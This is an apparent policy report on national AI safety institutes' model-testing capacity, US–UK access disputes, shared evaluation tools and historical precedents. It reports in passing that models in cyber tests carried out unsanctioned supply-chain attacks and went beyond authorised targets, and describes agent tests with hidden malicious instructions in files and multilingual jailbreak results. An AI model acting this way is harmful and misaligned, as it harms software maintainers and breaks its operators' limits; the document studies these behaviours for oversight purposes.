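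The institute also published the results of its cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The simulation has 32 stages and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and that no model completed another simulation, which imitates an industrial control system.

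Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 6 to 51 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The result shows that the model can carry out the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. It also does not directly describe the public version of GPT-5.5, because the institute tested the model in a controlled research environment.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example of British testing before release. Around the beginning of September 2026, the government confirmed that the institute had tested the model before OpenAI released it. The institute published findings on 28 September, after the launch. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government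 tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so these figures do not describe what ordinary customers would encounter.

Some recent models have no single release date. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. For such models, a test can reasonably count as "before release" if it came before the developer offered the model to the general public, with a note on whether selected customers already had it. Both British tests meet this standard, although in either case some outside users may already have had access.

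### The American record

The American centre probably has the widest access on paper. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its published assessments include those of the Chinese model DeepSeek and the open-weight GLM-5.2. Because these models are open, the centre could test them after release without the developers' help. The assessments count as tests of advanced models under the definition of substantive adoption, but they are not evidence of testing before release.

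Several reports indicate that American officials see models before release. Google gave the US government early access to Argon, according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Anthropic let unnamed American organisations test Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

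It is also unclear which part of the government does the testing. In August 2026 five senators asked the administration which agencies evaluate models and decide on restrictions. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) lists the American centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among the candidates. If an intelligence agency does most of the testing, the United States has the capacity to test models but its institute may not. The evidence does not include a named model that the centre tested before release in 2026.

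### The other institutes

| Body | Test before release | Test after release or of an open model | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra | Yes | October 2026 |
| United States | Yes in 2024, with the UK; a named model since then is missing | Yes, including DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 | October 2026 |
| European Union | No formal evaluation on record; voluntary tests missing | No formal evaluation on record; voluntary tests missing | December 2026 |
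| Japan | No test of its own | No test of its own | April 2026 |
| Singapore | Missing | Red-teamed a frontier model; whether before or after release is missing | September 2024 |
| Germany | Missing; the institute opened in August 2026 | Missing | October 2026 |
| Australia, Canada, France, India, Kenya, South Korea | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The entry for Japan is based on the Cabinet Office's assessment that the country's institute lacked the people and money to carry out evaluations. The EU AI Office can demand access, but developers are reluctant to grant it because the office is a regulator, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

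For most of the other bodies, "missing" is the only fair entry, because an institute may have tested a model early under an agreement that neither side has announced. Mythos 5.1 is an exception. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. If so, no Network member outside the US could have tested it before release, however capable its staff.

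### The dispute over access

The dispute over British access followed an American executive order of June 2026 that provided for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. According to RUSI, the American government sees the covered models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models are covered.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. As worded, the order also covered British government testers. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiations.

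Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. By August the White House was also deciding who could join the developers' early-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

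On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that others feared only Washington would review frontier models.

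On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

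The Americans may have finished testing Astra before the British tested it a few weeks before the official's statement, which would fit with the request, since it concerned the order of testing. But if the American review ends just before the launch, the British testers have no time to find a problem that the developer could fix.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British institute could presumably test the public versions like any other customer, but it stood to lose early access, and perhaps access without the safeguards.

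The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute regained access after 17 days, but that is the interval between the two newspaper reports, so the restriction itself may have lasted longer. The interval is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, though it is uncertain whether the White House played any part in Anthropic's decision on that model.

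Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether the institute has since tested Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the testing as having "resumed" and says the Americans had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US.

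Britain used diplomacy to regain access to unreleased models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan lobbied for the reversal of American policy. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited talks at the United Nations in New York and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Few other governments with institutes have similar connections, and even the British arrangement depends on continued American goodwill.

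The dispute strengthened existing calls for a British law. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation. In November the parliamentary committee recommended a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with power to delay or ban a model's deployment.

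Such a law would help if a developer were reluctant to share its model, but much less if the American government were reluctant to allow it. A company that received conflicting orders from the British and American governments would probably obey the American one and keep its model out of Britain. The EU could face the same problem if it demanded a model that the Commerce Department had forbidden its developer to share.

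### What silence about testing means

In January 2026, an MP asked which companies had given the institute early access and said that Google DeepMind had already done so for Gemini 3. Narayan did not confirm this or say whether other companies had done the same. American practice is even more secretive. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged President Trump to publish the review framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

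A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that an institute does not test models when testing usually leaves a public trace. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute has a 50 per cent chance of testing models and that, if it does, it has an 80 per cent chance of leaving a trace within two years. If two years pass without one, the probability that it tests models falls to about 17 per cent. If the chance of leaving a trace were only 30 per cent, the probability would fall only to about 41 per cent. A lack of evidence is therefore more informative in a country with an open government, where testing is more likely to leave a trace.

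Even the discreet British institute has left many traces of its testing in ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and developers' publications. If a body has been open for years and no minister, developer or auditor has mentioned a test, secret testing becomes less likely. The lack of any mention is not proof, and information about the body's staff would be more reliable evidence.

### Tests that do not change a release

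The British government says the tests make a difference. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but outsiders cannot check how many of these the developers fixed, or whether the developers would have found them without the institute. Testers now need longer to find a universal jailbreak, but this may not be due to the institute either, because companies have also been improving their safeguards on their own.

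A test may be useful whether or not the developer changes the model before release. The British government used the test result for Anthropic's Mythos model to warn companies that cyberattacks could become faster and easier, and urged their boards to discuss cybersecurity regularly.

According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis did not prevent Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. This is a good argument for binding rules on products but a weaker one against testing, since the institute concentrates on security risks and may never have examined Grok for this problem.

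According to RUSI, developers acknowledge that many of their evaluations use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and that the results vary with chance and with the software around the model. A test before release can therefore miss what a model will do in practice, so institutes have good reason to test again afterwards.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates what an outside test can add. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. But Astra did worse than Sol in the British simulations. The two tests measured different behaviour in different conditions, so both results may be right. OpenAI's system card for Astra described the troubling results of independent evaluations, but Socket notes that the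 launch announcement left them out.

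## Capacity borrowed through shared tools and joint tests

Few institutes could have run the British tests of GPT-6 Astra, but all of them can read the findings and use some of the same software. An institute has borrowed capacity when it can do something only by using another body's testing software or ready-made test questions (tools), its ways of designing, running and scoring tests (methods), the findings of tests it has run (results), or its arrangement with a developer to use a model (access).

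Lenders can take back some of these more easily than others.

| Loan | What the borrower still has to supply | Whether the lender can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Staff, computing power and a model to test | Not if the software is open-source, though the lender can stop maintaining it |
| Methods | Staff who can apply them | Not after publication |
| Results | Someone who can judge how reliable they are | Only for future results |
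| Access | Staff, tests and computing power | Yes, and so can the developer or its government |

There is no evidence that members of the Network have given one another access to an unreleased model. The closest case is the joint British and American test of an Anthropic model in November 2024. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) counted this test among the first real signs of collaboration. But each institute had its own arrangement with Anthropic, so neither needed the other's access.

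### Inspect

In May 2024 the British institute made Inspect, its software for evaluating AI models, available to anyone. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped it would be "a building block" for other safety institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*.

Interoperable Europe's *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform* describes the three parts of an Inspect evaluation. A dataset holds the test questions and target answers. A solver puts the questions to the model and can let it use tools such as a command line. A scorer marks the answers, sometimes with the help of a second AI model. In a hacking test, for example, the dataset might hold 40 puzzles, the solver would give the model a simulated computer to attack, and the scorer would check whether the model had found a piece of hidden text. Inspect also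 keeps detailed logs, so testers can look for faults afterwards.

By late 2024, more than 50 contributors had added to the Inspect software, including other safety institutes and AI companies, according to UK AISI. By mid-2026 there were more than 240, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Among independent evaluators, Apollo Research gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its platform on it. UK AISI says other government institutions also use Inspect but does not name them.

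A small team that downloads Inspect still has most of the work to do. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* explains that users have to install the software, find a model they can test and write a script for any evaluation that is not ready-made. Serious testing also requires isolated machines for running untrusted code, a system for managing and auditing calls to developers' interfaces, and computers to host open models. UK AISI spent two years building all this. Its Engineering Playbook, published in mid-2026, describes the set-up and links to the public code. A new institute can copy the design, but it has to pay for the machines and hire people to maintain them.

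An institute that borrows tools also needs test questions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guidance document from the Network (NAAIMES), points evaluators to Inspect and to Moonshot, a similar Singaporean toolkit. But it warns that the best models may all score near the top of a public test, so the test no longer separates them, and that a model may have seen the questions in training. An institute that only borrows has no private questions to use instead, and the guidance does not explain how to write new ones. It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, which are probably where a small institute most needs help.

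### The joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. In the pilot, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems, reading comprehension questions and a test of general knowledge in 14 languages. The mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to produce new findings, but the Network used them because it wanted to learn how several institutes could run a test together. The experts met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers.

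In the next exercise, which the Network first reported in February 2025, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The testers used 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, though some translations were only partial. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were strongest against requests to violate intellectual property and weakest against jailbreaks. In five languages, including Swahili and Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

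Britain led a separate set of cyber tests in the same exercise, using Inspect. Japan compared a model's results in Japanese and English on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. A common tool let members exchange expertise efficiently, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested two models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, for example in a file the agent had to read. The larger, closed-weight model handled about 46 per cent of tasks safely on average,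 and the smaller, open-weight model about 23 per cent. With 156 tasks per language, a rate of 46 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

The testers also compared two AI judges with human markers. The judges disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one case an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the task as harmless.

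In the cyber part of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt brought almost no improvement, and uncertainty fell little after five attempts. A small institute could use these findings to halve the cost of a similar test, though agents have improved a great deal since. On about half of the easier tasks, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, which is a reason for caution about the results on fraud and leaks, since those come from single runs.

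None of the exercises is evidence of testing before release. The models named in the reports were already public. Seah and colleagues do not name theirs, but most had open weights, and nothing in their account suggests early access to the closed ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise by October 2026. It also records what each member did, and many annotated, meaning their staff read and marked the models' answers.

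| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language tests and ran the models | Led the fraud and leak tests and ran the models |
| United Kingdom | Led the cyber tests and ran the models | Led the cyber tests and ran the models |
| Japan | Co-led the language tests and ran its own | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests |
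| France | Contributed a cyber test and annotated | Contributed tasks and ran its own variations |
| South Korea | Translated and annotated | Ran its own variations |
| European Union | Commented on the cyber analysis | Ran cyber tests |
| Canada | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |
| Kenya | Annotated | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and annotated |
| United States | Commented on the cyber analysis | Did not take part |

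According to these records, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office had each run tests of AI models by July 2025, so their entries for tests of public models change to yes. However, the models may not have been among the most advanced of the day, and varying someone else's test is easier than building one. Australia also ran tests before it had an institute. It drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

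Japan's Cabinet Office judged in April 2026 that J-AISI lacked the people and money to carry out evaluations. That is hard to reconcile with Japan's tests of February 2025, but partners may have done much of the work. For example, Japan's National Institute of Informatics supplied some of the test questions.

Kenya's record is better than its lack of published figures suggested. Each report lists about four Kenyan authors, and Adan and colleagues describe the Kenyan institute as having a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own.

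### The principles of February 2026

On 13 February 2026 the Network published the points its members had agreed on after their meeting in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it. They should explain their methods so that others can repeat them, and choose settings that suit the purpose, since a model's best performance may differ from its everyday performance. Even when resources are short, they should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and state the main findings in terms that non-specialists understand. Evaluators should make results robust, for example by estimating uncertainty and making tests resemble real use. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

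Members had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to measure first when money and time are short, or how much to publish about dangerous abilities. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and did not know how best to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools. In July 2026 France's institute published its paper on what to measure first, Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada's wrote about disclosure. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute favoured openness about aims and methods but would withhold details such as datasets on weapons and successful jailbreaks.

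The principles are not binding, and most experienced evaluators would probably accept them already, so they are mainly useful to newcomers. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the consensus reflects many of the American centre's efforts, and the centre takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect "American values" and counter authoritarian influence. A small institute that borrows the centre's methods may therefore also adopt another government's priorities, although principles this general leave little room for that.

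### The case for borrowing

The argument for borrowing capacity assumes that institutes can share evaluation results, that repeating tests is wasteful, and that local languages and uses need local testers. If all three assumptions hold, a small institute should test what it is best placed to test and rely on others for the rest.

The premise that countries can share test results is plausible because a result describes the model, which is much the same everywhere, so a Kenyan minister can use a British finding as well as a British minister can. The premise is most convincing for open models, since anyone can download the same parameters and repeat the test. It is weaker for the most dangerous models, because agreements with developers and the risk of misuse limit what an institute can pass on. Even the Canadian paper, which argues for as much openness as possible, recommends withholding the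 most sensitive details.

Repeating tests wastes money and scarce staff time. If a set of 5,000 agent runs costs $50,000, ten institutes running the same set spend $500,000 to learn roughly what one could have learned for $50,000. But some repetition is useful as a check. In the July 2025 cyber tests, the institutes reached a sensible compromise. They all ran the same baseline tests to make sure that their set-ups agreed, and then each varied different settings.

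The AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, which is the best evidence that languages need local testers. Vij and colleagues also found that models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would seem impolite. A marker who expects an English-style refusal could misread such answers. Local knowledge also affects the choice of tasks, as with the Kenyan tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. This evidence supports involving native speakers and local experts, but they could work at a university, so it does not establish that every country needs its own institute. The Network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member.

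Members have begun to specialise. Singapore has concentrated on languages and everyday risks, and Britain on cyber-attacks, while Australia and Canada led the Network's research agenda on AI-generated content, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Specialising gives a small institute something to offer in return for what it borrows, but it also means few other members can check the specialist's work.

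### Objections

An institute that lends capacity to others can withdraw it. The American institute helped to lead the pilot, only commented on the cyber analysis in February 2025 and took no part in July. Hersey had already reported concerns about its future in November 2024. Its tools remained available, and the cyber testers of July 2025 used the American centre's version of Cybench without its involvement. Access to models is much easier to lose than software, as Britain found in autumn 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models. Any country that relied on British findings about those models would have lost that information too.

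A borrower without evaluators also has to take a reported score on trust, though checking a result costs far less than producing it. If a lender reports a success rate of 40 per cent and each run costs $10, a borrower could repeat 50 runs for $500. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the check would catch a large error but not a small one. The borrower would need at least one competent evaluator and access to the same model, which it is unlikely to have if the model is unreleased.

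Institutes that share a tool also share its errors. Suppose a test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. Three institutes using separate tests with independent errors would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If all three use the same faulty test, the chance stays at 20 per cent, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look well confirmed. Real tools have faults. In the agent exercise, a simulated search tool did not support common search terms, so agents that used it normally could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

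This objection is weaker for open-source software because many users can find and fix its faults. Members can also vary a shared test. France noticed that the AI judges had to identify the type of task they were marking, which the testers already knew, so it wrote a simpler prompt and tried it on a different model.

### When borrowing builds ability

An institute has gained ability from borrowing if it could repeat the test on the next model without the lender. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office had no documented model runs in February 2025, but all three ran tests five months later. They may already have had the ability, but the joint exercises at least gave them a reason to use it. Japan, by contrast, went from running its own tests to translating and annotating.

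Kenya's staff went from marking answers to writing new tasks, but Singapore ran the tasks and set the rules for scoring them. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, money and model access it requires. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, teams that controlled only the design never became more than partly independent. The researchers concede that this follows partly from their definitions, and the sample is small.

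The same study suggests that independence can be cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used a grant to pay for about 20 hours on advanced processors. A team at South African universities had no specific funding and used its own computers and paid cloud services. Both reached a high degree of independence, but they were testing speech recognition and tweet analysis, which takes far less computing power than testing a frontier agent.

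Kenya needs no permission to run the Swahili tests again, because Vij and colleagues put the test questions in a public repository, the software is open-source, and both models have open weights. It needs only a suitable computer and someone who can operate it. Adan and colleagues found no record of a right to repeat the language tests. They may be too pessimistic about Kenya's position, although it would be weaker with a closed model.

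Borrowed capacity replaces an institute's own when the institute only scores answers produced on another institute's computers and its government sees no reason to pay for more. To prevent this, Adan and colleagues recommend that each member lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and receive computing power and model access directly. They also want written terms lasting several years, and the right for members to publish separately and keep using the data. The simplest first step would be for each member to run the tests in its own language and check the results against Singapore's.

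Canada has no documented model runs either, despite a pledge of C$50 million. The records don't show whether it chose to concentrate on translation and annotation or had no choice. If it was a choice, Canada could probably afford to reverse it, whereas Kenya might need outside money to do so.

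## Earlier state agencies that spread faster than their capacity

Kenya may still turn borrowed capacity into its own, but AI safety institutes are at most three years old, too young to show how often this happens. Older kinds of agency give better evidence because many have had decades to grow or decline. During the twentieth century, governments copied science ministries, independent central banks, regulatory agencies and human rights commissions from one another, sometimes creating bodies with little capacity.

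### Science ministries

UNESCO encouraged its member states to set up science policy offices, and many did, including states with little science. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, argued that states can create offices because they have learned from others, in this case UNESCO, what a modern state should have. The usual explanation is that a state's economic, social, political or military situation creates a need, and domestic groups persuade the state to add an office to meet it. If that were the only cause, science ministries would appear mainly in countries with research to direct.

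A country with few scientists could still have had a use for a science ministry, because its government might have wanted more scientists and needed an office to train and fund them. CFG makes a similar case for AI safety institutes. The argument is reasonable, and it can be tested. If a ministry was building capacity, it should have had more researchers and a larger research budget ten years later than it would have had otherwise. Finnemore set out to explain why governments founded these ministries, and their founding alone does not show whether they built capacity.

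The British government played a similar role in the spread of AI safety institutes, but UNESCO was an international organisation with a permanent staff and nearly worldwide membership. The British government also has reasons to run an institute besides teaching others, so its interest in teaching may fade more easily.

### Independent central banks

Central banks offer the best evidence on the gap between law and practice, because researchers have measured both in the same countries. A central bank controls a country's money supply. Economists generally advise governments not to interfere with this, since a government short of money may be tempted to make the bank create more, which raises prices.

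Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, studied up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's charter on 16 legal features, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). These included the governor's term of office, who could dismiss the governor, whether price stability was the bank's main aim, and how much the bank could lend to the government. They combined the scores into one index, with half the weight on limits on lending to the government. They left out how governments applied the law because they wanted to measure that separately.

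By this index, industrial and developing countries looked almost the same in the 1980s, with median scores of 0.33 and 0.34. Argentina's central bank would have seemed more independent than Japan's to someone who had read only their charters.

To measure practice, they counted how often each bank changed its governor. A government that often replaces governors can choose people who will do what it wants, and a governor who expects to leave within a year has little reason to start a long-term policy. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Over the four decades, Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, so governors lasted about 13 months on average. No industrial country averaged more than 0.2 changes a year, while more than half of the developing countries did. The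 legal term of office and the decade together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover.

They also surveyed monetary policy specialists and got enough answers to score 23 countries. The survey asked about practice, for example whether the limits on lending to the government were tight and who won when the bank and the government disagreed. Only two industrial countries scored below the median, and only four developing countries above it. This evidence agrees with the turnover figures, although it is more subjective and the specialists were not a random sample.

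The following figures from Cukierman and colleagues are all for the 1980s. Their inflation figures are in logarithms, which look much lower than ordinary percentages when inflation is very high, so the table converts them to percentages.

| Country | Legal independence (0 to 1) | Changes of governor a year | Average yearly inflation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
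| Honduras | 0.43 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Peru | 0.43 | 0.30 | About 190 |
| Brazil | 0.21 | 0.80 | About 230 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | About 320 |

Honduras and Peru had the same score for legal central bank independence but very different inflation. Turnover of governors is also an imperfect measure of independence, since Japan and Peru changed governors equally often. A governor who stays for decades may simply be obedient, and Cukierman and colleagues suspected this was the case in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom.

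Over all the decades studied, central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but had no detectable relation to inflation in developing countries, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor. The estimate implies that if a developing country whose governors lasted four years had 10 per cent inflation, a similar country whose governors lasted 16 months would typically have had about 30 per cent. Rapid turnover tended to lead to high inflation in the next decade. High inflation also tended to lead to rapid turnover in the next decade, probably because it damaged the bank's reputation and made it easier for the government to interfere.

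*Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), a working paper with turnover data for more countries and for the 1990s, casts doubt on the link between turnover and inflation. After controlling for other influences, it often found no significant relation, and where it did find one, the result depended on including countries with very high inflation. The relation may therefore describe a few extreme cases, such as Argentina, better than developing countries in general. This does not affect the gap between law and practice, which Cukierman and colleagues found by comparing charters with turnover and questionnaire answers, without using inflation.

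Governments have continued to change their central bank laws. *Measures of Central Bank Autonomy*, an International Monetary Fund paper, found that legal autonomy rose significantly between 1992 and 2003, particularly in developing countries. In most cases the process had three stages, starting with laying the political foundations. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* describes five decades of reform, generally towards more independence from the executive. Both studies measure the design of the banks, so they do not show whether the banks became more independent in practice.

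In the industrial countries, the relation between central bank law and inflation came from the limits on lending to the government. The rules on the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant. This may be because outsiders can notice when a government breaks a precise lending limit, while a general aim is easy to reinterpret. If the same holds for AI safety institutes, a duty to test every new model of a certain kind and report the result to parliament would be worth more than a general instruction to study the risks of advanced AI.

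Outsiders can also measure turnover without the bank's help, by counting governors. AI safety institutes have no equally simple measure of practice. The nearest equivalent is probably a dated list of the models each institute has tested.

### Regulatory agencies

An autonomous regulatory agency supervises part of the economy, such as telecommunications or electricity, at some distance from ministers. *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, 2011) records when governments established such agencies in 48 countries and 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007. An earlier version (2009) covered 16 sectors and went back to the 1920s. *Regulation in the Age of Globalization* (Gilardi, Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2006) also found that agencies had spread widely, across seven sectors in 36 countries, and described this as a transfer of authority from politicians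 and ministries to technocrats.

Jordana and colleagues examined both countries and sectors as possible sources of the model, and how their roles changed as the agencies spread. A government that wants an electricity regulator can copy another country's, or it can copy the telecommunications regulator it already has. Copying its own regulator is easier because it already has lawyers who know how to draft the statute and officials who know how to run such a body.

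Some AI safety institutes, such as Germany's and Singapore's, also grew out of existing domestic bodies. These institutes may have capacity from the first day, but it may be for a different job. Telecommunications engineers do not necessarily know how to evaluate AI models, just as a country can have a good telecommunications regulator without having a good electricity regulator.

Data on when agencies began do not show how many inspectors they hired or how many decisions they made. Human rights institutions are a better precedent for studying performance.

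### National human rights institutions

A national human rights institution is a public body, such as a commission or an ombudsman's office, that promotes and protects human rights within its own country. The United Nations has promoted such bodies since 1993, and they have spread to almost 120 countries, according to Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*

Koo and Ramirez (2009), in *National Incorporation of Global Human Rights*, examined why governments adopted national human rights institutions between 1966 and 2004. They used event history analysis, which estimates how different conditions change the rate at which countries adopt something. They tested two hypotheses. The first was that governments adopt an institution when their own circumstances make it easy and sensible. The second was that governments respond to international influences, such as the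 number of human rights organisations and conferences, the number of countries that have already adopted the institution, and their own links to international bodies. The results supported both hypotheses for human rights commissions, but only the second for the traditional ombudsman's office.

Countries probably also founded AI safety institutes for a mixture of domestic and international reasons. The United States had leading AI developers to test, while Kenya's reasons were more international than domestic. Institutions founded for international reasons are not necessarily weak, and research on what human rights institutions did after their founding supports this.

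Cole and Ramirez (2013), in *Conditional Decoupling: Assessing the Impact of National Human Rights Institutions*, followed countries from 1981 to 2004. Their models allowed for the possibility that governments that set up a human rights commission differ from others in ways that also affect abuse. All types of institution improved a country's long-term record on torture and other physical abuses, but none improved its record on civil and political rights, such as voting and free speech.

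Abuses appeared to rise at first and fell only about five years after the founding, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Ramirez attributed the initial rise to better reporting. He compared it to a new policy against sexual harassment, which leads to more complaints because people feel able to make them. AI safety institutes could have a similar effect, because officials hear about more dangerous abilities and faulty safeguards once a country starts testing models, even if the models are no worse than before.

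Indonesia's human rights commission came to do more than its founder seems to have wanted. President Suharto, a dictator, created it in 1993, shortly before an international conference on human rights, and staffed it with generals. Critics said he wanted to make the country look good. Yet the members began to take the work somewhat seriously, for example by identifying prisoners whom the state had jailed without a clear charge or trial. Abuses had fallen by 1998, but the commission can't take all the credit, because Suharto lost power that May. Still, its members were already doing some of the work its name implied, which is a change from symbolic towards substantive adoption.

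The gains can also reverse. After a change of government, Argentina set up a commission to investigate past abuses, but torture and arbitrary detention returned during the economic troubles of the 1990s. *The Myth of the Self-Restraining State*, a dissertation on South Korea's commission between 2001 and 2012, argues that the government founded the commission so that South Korea would be recognised as an advanced country. It traces the commission's rise and fall and concludes that the state kept control over whether to follow international norms. South Korea's AI institute faces the same risk because its future also depends on the government of the day.

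Agencies in rich democracies can also lose capacity. Linos and Pegram cite a 2012 press report that the British Equality and Human Rights Commission's workforce had been halved. The commission still existed and still had its legal mandate, so a count of institutions would not have shown the loss.

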